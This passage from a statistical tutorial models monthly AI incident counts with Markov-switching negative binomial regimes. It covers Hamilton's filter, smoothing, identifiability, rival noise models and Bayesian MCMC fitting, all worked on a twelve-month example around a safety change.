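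The filter needs a starting probability for the first month. Hamilton lists the long-run share, one half, and a value estimated from the data as options. Here the starting probability of the low-rate regime is 0.05, which is what the prediction step gives if the system was certainly in the high-rate regime the month before. Month 1 has 17 incidents, a count with probability 0.0250 in the low-rate regime and 0.0431 in the high-rate regime. Multiplying each by its regime's starting probability gives 0.05 × 0.0250 = 0.00125 and 0.95 × 0.0431 = 0.0410. Dividing the first product by their sum gives a filtered probability of 0.030 for the low-rate regime.

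Odds make the remaining months quicker to work out. The odds of the low-rate regime are its probability divided by that of the high-rate regime, and the last two steps together multiply the predicted odds by the likelihood ratio g_L/g_H. The factorials in the two probabilities cancel, leaving

g_L(Y)/g_H(Y) = (5/3)^5 × (5/6)^Y.

The first factor is 12.9, and each incident multiplies the ratio by 5/6. At 14 incidents the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the predicted probability is almost unchanged. A month with 8 incidents favours the low-rate regime by 3 to 1. The most a single month can favour that regime is 13 to 1, when there are no incidents. Evidence for the high-rate regime has no upper limit, and 31 incidents favour it by 22 to 1.

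Under a Poisson model, the ratio is e^10/2^Y. Its neutral point, 14.4 incidents, is close to the negative binomial model's, but each additional incident halves the ratio. With eight incidents, the ratio is 86 to 1 in favour of the low-rate regime.

### The twelve months

The table gives the probability of the low-rate regime at each stage. The smoothed probabilities also use later counts and come from a second pass described below. The last column shows the filter's results when the counts are modeled as Poisson.

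| Month | Count | Predicted | Likelihood ratio, low to high | Filtered | Smoothed | Filtered, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.050 | 0.58 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 31 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.053 | 1.44 | 0.075 | 0.031 | 0.221 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.118 | 0.23 | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.077 | 2.49 | 0.172 | 0.115 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 29 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.132 | 0.000 |
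| 7 | 8 | 0.065 | 2.99 | 0.172 | 0.543 | 0.819 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.205 | 0.83 | 0.177 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.209 | 5.17 | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.570 | 1.73 | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.995 |
| 11 | 13 | 0.677 | 1.20 | 0.715 | 0.869 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.694 | 2.99 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.999 |

For example, the filtered probability of the low-rate regime in month 8 is 0.177, so the predicted probability for month 9 is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.177 = 0.209, or odds of 0.264. Observing five incidents in month 9 multiplies these odds by 5.17 to give 1.37, which is a probability of 0.577. Month 9, the third month after the safety change, is the first in which the low-rate regime is more likely than not. By month 12 the probability has reached 0.87.

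The Poisson filter detects the change sooner, with a probability of 0.82 in month 7, but it also gives 0.70 in month 5, before the developer had changed anything. The next month brought 29 incidents and pushed the probability back to almost zero. Months 5 and 7 had 9 and 8 incidents, so they were hard to tell apart at the time, and the negative binomial filter gives 0.17 for both. The Poisson filter treats one low count as strong evidence, which explains both its early success in month 7 and its false alarm in month 5.

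The filter's speed of response depends on α. With α = 0.1, which is as defensible as 0.2 for this series, the filtered probability is 0.23 in month 5, 0.82 in month 9 and 0.97 in month 12. The starting value matters much less. Starting at 0.5 would raise the probability in month 5 from 0.172 to 0.186 and in month 6 by only 0.001, because the 31 incidents in month 2 had already removed most of the starting value's influence.

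These calculations don't use the date of the safety change, since they assume a switch is equally likely every month. Hamilton's 2014 chapter allows transition probabilities to depend on other information, so an analyst could assume that the change had an even chance of moving the system out of the high-rate regime. The filtered probability is then 0.75 in month 7 and 0.95 in month 12. But under that assumption the predicted probability for month 7 is already 0.51 before that month's count is included, so the result would depend heavily on a developer's confidence in its own repair. The analyst can't estimate the right figure accurately from the data either, because, as Hamilton notes in his 2005 article, most series contain too few switches to estimate such effects accurately, and this one contains at most a handful.

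### Looking back with the whole series

The filtered probability of a regime in a given month uses only data up to that month, which suits decisions made at the time. An analyst reviewing the year afterwards can use the *smoothed probability*, which draws on the whole series. Kim published an efficient way to compute it in 1994, and free software such as statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models* pairs Kim's method with Hamilton's filter.

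The calculation starts at the last month, where the filtered and smoothed probabilities are the same, and works backwards. If s_t is the smoothed probability of the low-rate regime, then

s_t = f_t × [p_LL × s_(t+1)/π_(t+1) + (1 − p_LL) × (1 − s_(t+1))/(1 − π_(t+1))].

Each fraction compares what the whole series implies about the following month with what the filter had predicted for it. If the later counts made the low-rate regime more likely in month t + 1 than predicted, they also make it more likely in month t, because regimes tend to last. For month 8 the formula gives

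0.177 × [0.95 × 0.840/0.209 + 0.05 × 0.160/0.791] = 0.68.

Using data through month 8, which had 15 incidents, the probability for that month was 0.18. Data from the next four months raised it to 0.68, although month 8's count had not changed.

In the smoothed column, the low-rate regime first becomes more likely than not in month 7, the first month after the safety change, with a probability of 0.54. The same quantities give the probability of a switch from high to low between any two consecutive months. It is f for the high-rate regime in the first month, times 0.05, times s/π for the low-rate regime in the second. For months 6 and 7 this is 0.41, so the developer's date is the most probable one, but the switch is still more likely to have happened at some other time or not at all. The probability is 0.14 for months 7 and 8, and 0.17 for months 8 and 9.

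Waiting one more month helps a great deal. Hamilton computes his recession index for each quarter only after the next quarter's output is known. He treats a value above 67 per cent as a reliable sign that a recession has begun, and a later fall below 33 per cent as a sign that it has ended. Under the same rule, the Poisson filter's false alarm disappears, because the probability for month 5 drops from 0.70 to 0.11 once the data for month 6 are included. A regulator using the negative binomial model would announce the low-rate regime in month 10, when the probability for month 9 reaches 0.69. However, Hamilton's thresholds suit the history of US recessions, and a regulator would have to set its own according to how much harm a false announcement would do.

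### The likelihood

The sum in the normalising step, π_t g_L(Y_t) + (1 − π_t) g_H(Y_t), is the probability of month t's count given all the earlier counts. In month 1 it was 0.0422. The product of the twelve sums is the likelihood, the probability of the entire series under the model. Its logarithm is −40.6.

This number is the sum, over every possible history of regimes, of the probability of the counts under that history times the probability of the history itself. Twelve months have 2^12 = 4,096 histories, and the 260 weeks studied by Malyshkina and colleagues have 2^260, a number with 79 digits. They concluded that maximum likelihood was of very limited use for such models because nobody observes the states, but the filter computes the same sum without listing any histories. According to Boldin, the filter's work is proportional to the number of periods times the square of the number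 of regimes, which is 12 × 2^2 = 48 for the running example.

An analyst can compare likelihoods to see which assumptions fit the data better. The Poisson version, with the same means and transition probabilities, has a log-likelihood of −43.8, so the twelve counts are about 26 times as probable with α = 0.2 as with α = 0. The calculation so far has treated every parameter as known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them, either by finding the values that maximise the likelihood or by averaging over plausible values.

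### What the filter implies about the next year

The filter also produces forecasts. If the filtered probability of the low-rate regime is 0.871 in month 12, the prediction step gives 0.834 for month 13 and an expected count of 0.834 × 10 + 0.166 × 20 = 11.7. Repeating the step moves the probability towards its long-run value of one half and the expected count towards 15, with a forecast of 14.0 for month 24. This rise comes from the assumption that the low-rate regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each month, not from evidence of a rise in the observed counts.

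A developer who believes the repair is permanent would set the chance of returning to the high-rate regime to zero. This gives a *change-point model*, in which the rate can fall once and never go back up. Hamilton considers it more prudent to allow for a return after most changes of regime, including changes of policy. A safety filter that stays in place is arguably different, though users may still find ways around it. The choice makes little difference to the estimate from the twelve counts. The probability of the low-rate regime in month 12 is 0.92 in the change-point model and 0.87 in the model that allows a return. The forecasts for month 24 differ more, with 10.4 incidents in the change-point model and 14.0 in the other.

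## When the data can tell a change of regime from noise

An analyst can estimate the regime means, α and the transition probabilities from real counts only if different values would produce different distributions of counts. Statisticians call this property *identification*. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether someone who knew the exact distribution of the observable data could recover the parameters. If not, a longer series would not help. The incident rate and the reporting probability cannot be separated this way, since the counts depend only on their product. The two regimes are identifiable under fairly mild conditions, but the theorems in effect assume an endless series, and a year of monthly counts has only twelve observations.

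### Switching adds scatter of its own

Switching would make the counts overdispersed even if they were Poisson within each regime. The variance in the running example would then be 40 instead of 90, with 15 from the average Poisson variance and 25 from the gap between the means. A single negative binomial distribution with a mean of 15 and α = 25/225, or about 0.11, has the same mean and variance. Bickel, Ritov and Rydén (1998), in *Asymptotic normality of the maximum-likelihood estimator for general hidden Markov models*, point out that statisticians often mix distributions to increase dispersion, and that a hidden Markov model increases it as a by-product.

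In practice, only the order of the counts can distinguish switching from independent noise, because the distributions of counts under the two models overlap by 89 per cent. The switching model's distribution has two shallow humps, near 10 and 19, while the negative binomial has one hump and a longer upper tail. If the switching model were true and an analyst received the counts without their dates, a typical year of data would favour it over the negative binomial by only about 1.5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about seven years. These figures assume that every parameter is known. If each regime has its own negative binomial scatter, the shape of the distribution is even less useful for distinguishing the models.

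### How much the order reveals

Given the regimes, the counts in different months are independent of each other. Any link between months must therefore come from the regimes. In the running example, two neighbouring months are both in the high-rate regime with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If the regimes were independent from month to month, it would be 0.25. The difference, 0.225, times the squared gap between the means, 100, gives a covariance of 22.5. In general, if w is the long-run share of time in the high-rate regime, the covariance between counts k months apart is

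Cov(Y_t, Y_(t+k)) = w(1 − w)(μ_H − μ_L)² ρ^k, where ρ = p_HH + p_LL − 1.

Here ρ is 0.9, the same factor that multiplies last month's probability in the filter's prediction step.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between neighbouring months. With Poisson regimes it is 22.5/40, or about 0.56. With α = 0.2 within each regime, the variance rises to 90 while the covariance stays at 22.5, so the correlation falls to 0.25. For independent noise the correlation is zero, however far apart the months are. Safari, Altman and Leroux (2017), in *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data*, describe this as a general difficulty, because the counts are never more strongly correlated than the hidden process behind them and are usually much less so. In the running example, the hidden regimes have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, compared with 0.25 for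 the counts when α = 0.2.

A sample correlation from n independent counts has a standard error of roughly 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.56 equals two standard errors after about 13 months, and one of 0.25 after about 60. Even with that much data, the sample correlation would fall below two standard errors by chance in roughly half of all series.

The figure of 60 months is also somewhat too low, because it assumes the long-run mean is known. An analyst has to estimate the mean from the same counts, and if the series happens to contain mostly high months, the estimate rises with them and hides part of the pattern. Allowing for this, the wait is nearer 90 months. In a series of only twelve months, the effect is so strong that the expected sample correlation is about zero even if the regimes are real. The likelihood also uses the correlations between months further apart, which are 0.23, 0.20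 and so on, so it draws more information from a series than a single correlation does. But estimating the mean weakens all of those correlations too.

In the running example, the sample correlation between neighbouring months' counts is −0.26, with a standard error of 0.29. The correlation is negative because the counts alternated between high and low before the safety change, and this outweighs the fall in counts between the two halves. By this measure, the twelve counts neither support lasting regimes nor rule them out.

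### Why three months in a row are enough

We can't determine what the regimes are from pairs of neighbouring months alone, however many pairs we have. The two models below have the same mean, variance and correlation between one month and the next.

| | Lasting regimes | Brief regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Regime means | 20 and 10 | 22.5 and 7.5 |
| Chance of staying | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average length of a spell | 20 months | 3.3 months |
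| α within each regime | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Mean and variance of the counts | 15 and 90 | 15 and 90 |
| Correlation, one month apart | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Correlation, two months apart | 0.23 | 0.10 |

A quiet spell lasts more than a year and a half on average in one model and about a season in the other, so a regulator would interpret them very differently. The analyst can distinguish them only by comparing incident counts two months apart.

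Three consecutive months supply everything that is missing. Write c₁ for the covariance between neighbouring months, c₂ for the covariance between months two apart, and T for the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean. For the two-regime model, with d the gap between the means,

c₂/c₁ = ρ, c₁²/c₂ = w(1 − w)d², T/c₂ = (1 − 2w)d.

The first ratio gives the persistence of the regimes. The square of the third expression plus four times the second equals d², which gives the gap d, and then the share w and the two means. In the running example, c₁ = 22.5, c₂ = 20.25 and T = 0, which give ρ = 0.9, d = 10 and w = ½. None of these quantities involves multiplying a month's count by itself, so the independent noise within each month averages out, whatever its size or shape. The analyst can then attribute the remaining variance to α.

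The general theorems rest on the same structure. Once we fix the regime of the middle month, the months before and after it are independent, so three consecutive counts act as three separate readings of one hidden state. Allman and colleagues start from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal's result that, under a simple condition, a three-way table of probabilities splits into hidden classes in only one way. This is not true of a two-way table, which here would hold the joint probabilities of two months' counts. Allman and colleagues then show that three consecutive observations identify a model with two regimes, even if the analyst records only whether each month's count was above or below some threshold. The result is "generic", meaning that it can fail, but only for a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values.

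Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, describe the exceptions. Their theorem takes the number of regimes as known and requires that the transition matrix have full rank and that the regimes' count distributions be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. With two regimes that both occur, this means that p_HH + p_LL ≠ 1 and that the two distributions differ. The joint distribution of three consecutive observations then determines the transition probabilities and both count distributions, with no assumption about their form. Three is also the minimum in general, according to *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015). Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden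 Markov models*, show that in larger models the count distributions need only all be different, and that the joint distribution of a long enough run of observations also identifies the number of regimes.

Earlier, Leroux (1989), in *Maximum likelihood estimation for mixture distributions and hidden Markov models*, assumed a form for the distributions and proved that maximum likelihood estimates converge on the true values as the series grows. This was a doctoral thesis, and its main theorem appeared as an article in 1992. Bickel and colleagues list the conditions. Apart from technical requirements, the chain must be able to reach every regime from every other without cycling in a fixed rhythm, the regimes must have different parameters, and the family must have identifiable finite mixtures. The last condition means that two different weighted averages of the family's members can never give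 the same distribution. The Poisson family satisfies it, and so does the negative binomial, as Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, reports from earlier work with Spragins.

This route works only if the negative binomial form is right. Gassiat and colleagues work with counts of gene fragments, for which the negative binomial has become the consensus choice, and remark that nobody has given a theoretical justification for it. Nobody has given one for AI incidents either. An analyst should therefore give little weight to regimes that depend on the exact shape of the distribution and leave little trace in the order of the counts.

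### Where identification breaks down

The theorems draw a sharp line between models that are identified and models that are not, but in a finite series the trouble begins well before the line. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, measured how quickly it grows. Let δ be the smaller of the two chances of switching, ε the size of p_HH + p_LL − 1, and ζ the distance between the two regimes' distributions. In the worst case, the number of observations needed to learn the parameters grows in proportion to

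1/(δ² ε⁴ ζ⁶).

Halving the chance of switching multiplies the required length of the series by 4, halving ε multiplies it by 16, and halving the distance between the regimes multiplies it by 64. These rates apply when the analyst assumes no particular form for the distributions. A negative binomial assumption, if correct, would make them less severe. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that when the usual fitting algorithm behaves erratically near these limits, the cause is mostly the lack of information in the data, so a better algorithm would not fix the problem.

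The distance ζ is zero when the regimes have equal rates and equal scatter. The transition probabilities then have no effect on the counts, so all their possible values fit equally well. A safety change that lowers the rate by a tenth brings ζ close to zero.

A small δ means that one regime is hardly ever visited or hardly ever left, which will be common in AI records. If the chance of staying in the same regime each month is 0.95, a twelve-month series has a 57 per cent chance of containing no switch, and the counts then give no information about the other regime's rate. A five-year series contains about three switches on average, so even the estimate of how long regimes last rests on about three events. If the analyst fits two regimes to a system that has only one, the second may end up empty or nearly a copy of the first, as *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*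 (2016) found with surplus regimes in simulations.

Even if a developer knew for certain that months 7 to 12 were all in the low-rate regime, they could not tell from those months whether a repair would last. The months contain five opportunities to return to the high-rate regime, and no return occurred. A permanent repair would explain that, but a 45 per cent chance of return each month would also produce such a run one time in twenty. Quiet spells would then last a little over two months on average. Only more quiet months can narrow the range of plausible return chances.

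The order of the counts doesn't help to distinguish the regimes when p_HH + p_LL = 1. The chance of being in the high-rate regime next month is then the same whatever the regime is now, so the counts are independent. Alexandrovich and colleagues show how to build rival models in this case. For example, take two Poisson regimes with means of 20 and 10, each equally likely every month. Mixing them in proportions of 80 to 20, and then 20 to 80, gives two new regimes with means of 18 and 12 that imply exactly the same distribution of counts. The new regimes are not Poisson, so an analyst can rule them out only by assuming that the true regimes are. A poorly chosen counting period can cause this problem. If high-rate spells last a few days, monthly totals will hardly show them, but daily or weekly counts might.

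If p_HH + p_LL is less than one, high and low months tend to alternate. Both the theorems and the model allow this, and the running example fits such a pattern rather well. One version has Poisson regimes with means of 27 and 11, never has two high months in a row, and moves from a low month to a high one with probability 3/8. It gives the twelve counts a log-likelihood of −38.3, compared with −40.6 for the values used so far, so the counts are about ten times as probable. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the new values to fit the counts. But if α is lowered to 0.1 and the switch to the low-rate regime is made permanent, with a one-in-six chance of happening each month, the log-likelihood still reaches only −39.5.

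On the alternating reading, months 2, 4 and 6 were isolated bad months, and the six months after the safety change happened to contain none. The regimes would then be real but unrelated to the change. This reading resembles the rival solutions that Boldin found in Hamilton's recession model, where the bad regime seldom lasted more than a quarter. Bickel and colleagues warn that the likelihood of a hidden Markov model usually has several peaks and that no method is guaranteed to find the highest. They advise starting the search from many different points. An analyst who wants regimes that last has to build that assumption into the model and should state it.

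Letting α differ between regimes creates a different problem, because the model can then separate regimes that have the same incident rate. Two regimes that both average 15 incidents, with α at 0.1 in one and 0.57 in the other, give the same overall mean and variance as the running example. Their distributions differ, so they are identified under the theorems, and a long series could reveal when the system moved between them. A program that reports two well-separated regimes may therefore have found only a change from steady months to erratic ones, with no change in safety. Rahmouni (2026), in *Frailty mixtures for count regression*, proposes a model meant to separate scatter within hidden classes from differences between them, though for counts over one fixed follow-up period and not for a monthly series. With a year of data, it is safer to keep α the same in both regimes and check whether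 the conclusion holds for a few different values.

The last ambiguity, over how the regimes are labeled, is harmless. Swapping the labels, along with the corresponding rates and transition probabilities, doesn't change the distribution of the counts. With r regimes there are r! equivalent labelings, or two in our case, so the theorems above all establish identification only "up to label swapping". An analyst can fix the labels by calling the regime with the larger mean the high-rate one. In simulation the labels can switch partway through a run, which requires some care.

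### Noise that persists

So far the alternative to regimes has been noise that is independent from month to month. Noise that persists is harder to tell from regimes because it produces the same pattern in the order of the counts. Safari and colleagues describe the two main ways to model it, using a distinction the statistician David Cox drew in 1981. In an observation-driven model, past counts directly affect the next one, while in a parameter-driven model, an unobserved process changes the mean. Markov switching is parameter-driven, but so are models in which the mean drifts smoothly, without regimes.

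The best-known observation-driven models for counts are the integer-valued GARCH models, named after a method for tracking volatility in financial markets. In the simplest version, each month's expected count depends on the previous month's count and on the previous month's expected count:

μ_t = c + aY_(t−1) + bμ_(t−1).

A high count raises the next month's mean, and the effect then fades by a factor of a + b each month. This is a natural description of copycat misuse. *An Integer GARCH model for a Poisson process with time varying zero-inflation* (2022) credits Ye, Garcia, Pourahmadi and Lord with a 2012 negative binomial version.

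Such a model can closely match the pattern of counts that regimes produce. With c = 1.5, a = 0.16, b = 0.74 and α = 0.27, the counts have a mean of 15, a variance of 90, and correlations of 0.25, 0.23, 0.20 and so on, the same as in the running example at every distance. But the model has no high-rate or low-rate regime. Its clusters occur because incidents temporarily raise the rate of further incidents.

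A latent autoregression, which is a parameter-driven model, does the same. The logarithm of the mean moves a little each month and tends to return slowly to its long-run level, as it might if public interest in AI failures rose and fell. Safari and colleagues show that this model and two-regime switching are both special cases of one proposed by Zeger in 1988, with the same formulas for the variance and covariance. If the drifting factor has a variance of 0.11 and a month-to-month correlation of 0.9, and α is 0.2 as before, the mean and variance match the running example exactly and the correlations match almost exactly. *Semiparametric time series models driven by latent factor* (2020) notes that Zeger specified only the mean and variance of the counts given the hidden process. An analyst who specifies no more than that cannot distinguish jumps from drift.

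The two models differ in finer features, such as T, the average product of three consecutive deviations from the mean. In the running example, T is zero because the two regimes are equally common and equally far from the mean. In the latent autoregression, T is about 96 because the drifting mean has a longer tail on the high side. But the sampling error of T is so large that it would take about 26 years of monthly counts for this difference to reach two standard errors. A full likelihood comparison would need less data, but no plausible improvement would shorten the wait to the lifetime of an AI model.

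The number of regimes that fits best can be a misleading guide to which explanation is right. *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) states that when the fitted model is wrong in some respect, a large sample leads to the model closest to the data, which need not have the scientifically correct number of regimes. A smoothly drifting rate can look like two regimes in a short series and three or four in a longer one. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) recommends weighing formal criteria together with expert knowledge and the purpose of the study, and reporting the results of every candidate when there is no strong reason to prefer one.

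More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The model in *Modelling corporate defaults* combines regimes and contagion with economic conditions that affect all companies at the same time, so Hamilton's filter has to be modified to run on it. Berentsen and colleagues, who built the model, replace the unknown past value of the expected count with its average, so that the filter has to track only the current and previous regimes. A long history of defaults across a national economy can support a model this detailed, but twelve counts from one AI system could not.

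An analyst who only wants to compare incident rates before and after a safety change may not need to tell a change of regime from noise. Safari and colleagues simulated series of 100 and 1,000 counts from several models with persistent noise and estimated the effect of an outside variable on the mean. Ordinary Poisson regression, which ignores the persistence, was approximately unbiased throughout. When the data had two regimes that were far apart, its estimates were considerably less precise than those of a two-regime model, with relative efficiency as low as 55 per cent. When the mean drifted smoothly, Poisson regression did at least as well as the two-regime model. Models with three regimes behaved poorly even with 1,000 counts. So a simple regression can estimate how much the mean fell after a safety change, provided that the standard error accounts for persistent noise.

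In the running example, if the long-run mean stayed at 15 and the scatter were independent with α = 0.2, the two halves of the year would differ by 10 or more, in either direction, about once in 40 years. With the persistent noise described above, whether from regimes, copycats or drift, they would differ that much about once in 11 years. A developer who acts after a bad spell will see a fall of this size even more often.

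Evidence from outside the series can separate the explanations much faster than more months of counts. Malyshkina and colleagues found such evidence in the weather. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a dated log of when a jailbreak began to circulate and when the developer blocked it, or monthly counts from a similar system that received no repair. If both systems' counts fell together, a shared cause such as press interest would be the more likely explanation.

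## Fitting the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo

The filter needs values for the regime means, α and the transition probabilities, which an analyst with real counts does not know. The likelihood can also have several peaks, so the single best-fitting set of values may misrepresent what the data support. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes the analyst's beliefs about the unknown values before seeing the counts. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, which describes what to believe after seeing them. The posterior for this model has no usable formula, so *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) explores it by simulation. MCMC draws a long sequence of parameter values, each depending on the one before, and the sequence visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability.

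### Drawing the path or summing it out

The regimes are also unknown, and they can follow 4,096 possible paths over the twelve months. An obvious sampler would redraw one month's regime at a time while holding the others fixed, which is valid but slow. Suppose the current path has months 9, 10 and 11 in the low-rate regime. Moving month 10 alone to the high-rate regime requires two switches. If the chance of staying in a regime is 0.95 each month, two switches are together 361 times less probable than no switch. The month's 11 incidents are also 1.73 times more probable under the low-rate regime, so the sampler would make this change about once in 625 attempts. Malyshkina and colleagues avoided this problem by redrawing 10 to 14 weeks together, which requires calculating the probability of up to 2^14 = 16,384 combinations for each block.

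A better method draws the whole path at once. Carter and Kohn described it in 1994 for hidden states that vary continuously, and Chib adapted it to Markov switching in 1996. It runs the filter forwards through the series and then draws the regimes backwards from the last month. In the running example, month 12 comes out low with probability 0.871. If month t + 1 came out low, month t is low with probability

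p_LL × f_t / π_(t+1),

and if month t + 1 came out high, the probability is (1 − p_LL) × f_t / (1 − π_(t+1)). Month 11 is therefore low with probability 0.98 if month 12 is low, and 0.12 if it is high. When the backward pass reaches month 6 with month 7 low, it makes month 6 low with probability only 0.24, so about three-quarters of such paths have a switch at the date of the safety change.

Drawing each month separately from its smoothed probability would be simpler, but Betancourt (2025), in *Hidden Markov Models*, warns that this does not generally give realistic paths. Here it would put month 7 in the low-rate regime and month 8 back in the high-rate one in about 17 per cent of draws, when the correct joint probability is 0.3 per cent. *Markov switching zero-inflated space-time multinomial models for comparing multiple infectious diseases* (2024) reports that its sampler moved through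 the posterior much faster when it drew the whole path together than when it drew the hidden indicators one at a time. Its code adds the whole-path step to NIMBLE, an R package, and uses NIMBLE's built-in samplers for almost everything else.

The other solution samples only the five parameters (two rates, α and two transition probabilities). It doesn't need to draw a path because the filter sums over all paths when it computes the likelihood for any parameter values. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, works this way. Its main algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the log posterior to choose its moves, and the log posterior has no slope with respect to a regime that is either high or low. *Yes, despite what you may have heard* (2016), a blog post on fitting such models in Stan, adds that summing out discrete variables is often far more efficient than sampling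 them and sometimes works where sampling gets stuck.

Stan's reference page *Hidden Markov Models* documents a function that takes the log probability of each count under each regime, the transition matrix and the starting probabilities, and returns the log-likelihood. Exposure enters the log probabilities as an offset. Stan's *hmm example* shows how two companion functions draw regime paths and compute smoothed probabilities after fitting. The built-in functions accept only one transition matrix for the whole series. An analyst who wants the safety change to alter the chance of a switch has to program the filter by hand, using Betancourt's derivation for transition matrices that change over time.

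The likelihood of a long series can also be too small for a computer to represent. The highest log-likelihood that Malyshkina and colleagues observed was about −15,745, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds anything below about e^(−745) to zero. Rescaling the probabilities every month, as the filter's normalising step does, and adding up the logarithms of the scaling factors avoids this. Betancourt finds that rescaling is as robust as doing the whole calculation in logarithms and takes much less computation.

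Both solutions target the same posterior, and either is fast for twelve counts. Summing out the path takes less programming, but sampling the path makes it easier to see which observations inform each parameter, and that matters for this series.

### One sweep of the sampler

A sampler that draws the path updates each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of all the others. One full sweep goes as follows.

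1. Path: run the filter with the current parameter values and draw the twelve regimes backwards.
2. Transition probabilities: count how often the path leaves each regime and how often it stays. If the prior for an exit probability is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, draw a new value from the beta distribution with parameters a + exits and b + stays.
3. Regime rates: for each regime, take the months that the path assigns to it and draw a new rate given their counts, their exposure and α.
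4. Dispersion: draw a new α given the path and the rates.

The analyst repeats the sweep thousands of times and discards the early draws, which depend on the starting values. The share of the remaining paths in which a month is in the low state estimates the smoothed probability that the month was in that state. This estimate averages over plausible parameter values instead of using fixed ones.

Sometimes a path assigns no months to one regime. Step 3 then draws that regime's rate from the prior alone. If the prior is wide enough to produce expected counts of 0.01 or 10,000, later paths will hardly ever use the regime, and the sampler can run for a long time as if only one regime existed.

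The third step is easy when exposure is constant. The negative binomial formula raises p = αμ/(1 + αμ) to the power y, so a beta prior on p gives a beta posterior. For example, with α = 0.2, six months with 120 incidents add 120 to the first parameter of the prior and 6/α = 30 to the second. But if exposure changes from month to month, p does too, and the posterior is no longer a standard distribution.

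Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, solve this by adding one artificial random number per month. Let ψ = ln(αμ), which is the sum of ln α, the offset ln E and the regime's log rate ln(qλ). As a function of ψ, the probability of a count y is proportional to

(e^ψ)^y / (1 + e^ψ)^b, with b = y + 1/α.

Polson and colleagues show that this equals 2^(−b) e^(κψ) times the average of e^(−ωψ²/2) over ω, where κ = (y − 1/α)/2 and ω follows a distribution they call Pólya-Gamma. For any fixed ω, the expression has the shape of a normal curve in ψ with mean κ/ω and variance 1/ω, so a normal prior on the log rate gives a normal posterior.

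The third step therefore becomes two draws. The sampler draws each month's ω from a Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters b and ψ, and then each regime's log rate from a normal distribution. If the log rate has a prior mean m and variance v, the new distribution has precision (one divided by the variance) 1/v + Σω and mean

[m/v + Σ(κ − ω ln(αE))] / (1/v + Σω),

where the sums run over the months in that regime. In month 1, with 17 incidents, α = 0.2 and a current mean of 20, κ is 6 and ω averages 4.76. At that value, the month acts like a normal measurement centred on ψ = 1.26, which corresponds to an expected count of 17.6.

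The method needs no tuning, but it slows down as the counts grow, because the original algorithm adds up about one random draw per incident. In a simulation by Polson and colleagues with an average count of 8, it produced 285 effectively independent draws per second, compared with 73 for a standard alternative. With an average count of 24, it produced 52, compared with 87 for the alternative. The slowdown hardly matters for a year with 180 incidents, but it could matter for a database with thousands of entries a month.

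### Choices for updating α

The simplest way to update α is a Metropolis step. The sampler proposes a new value near the current one and computes likelihood times prior at both. If the product is higher at the new value, the sampler accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. For example, for the path that switches once, after month 6, with means of 20 and 10, the log-likelihood of the counts is −37.23 at α = 0.1 and −37.97 at α = 0.2. With a prior that is flat in ln α, the sampler would accept a move from 0.1 to 0.2 with probability e^(−0.74), or 47 per cent. Malyshkina and colleagues use such steps on ln α and adjust the step sizes so that the sampler accepts about 30 per cent of proposals.

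*Lognormal and Gamma Mixed Negative Binomial Regression* (2012) gives an update for α that needs no tuning. It treats a negative binomial count as the total size of a Poisson-distributed number of clusters. Given the number of clusters in each month, a gamma prior on 1/α leads to a gamma posterior. *Bayesian Gamma-Negative Binomial Modeling of Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Data* (2019) draws that number by going through the month's incidents and letting the kth one start a new cluster with probability (1/α)/(1/α + k − 1). With α = 0.2, eight incidents make about five clusters on average.

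However, this update holds p fixed. Because μ = (1/α) × p/(1 − p), a new α also changes both regime means. An analyst who wants separate priors on α and the means has to correct for this or use a Metropolis step. *Bayesian Inference for Gamma Models* (2021) handles an unknown α with a different scheme that needs three sets of artificial variables.

Pólya-Gamma variables are also hard to combine with a gradient-based sampler such as Stan's, because α affects the distribution of ω, whose density is an infinite series. *A Hybrid NUTS-Gibbs Sampler with State Space Marginalization* (2026) suggests updating α from the plain negative binomial likelihood just before drawing ω, but does not test the efficiency of this approach. If the analyst sums out the path, which is the best choice for a single short series, Stan can sample α like any other parameter and none of these devices is needed.

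### What the priors contribute

With only a year of counts, the estimates of some parameters depend mostly on the prior, most clearly those of the exit probabilities. Suppose the analyst knew that the system switched once, from the high-rate regime to the low-rate regime, after month 6. The path would then include five stays and one exit from the high-rate regime, and five stays and no exits from the low-rate regime. With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), the posterior mean exit probabilities are 2/8 = 0.25 for the high-rate regime and 1/7, or about 0.14, for the low-rate regime.

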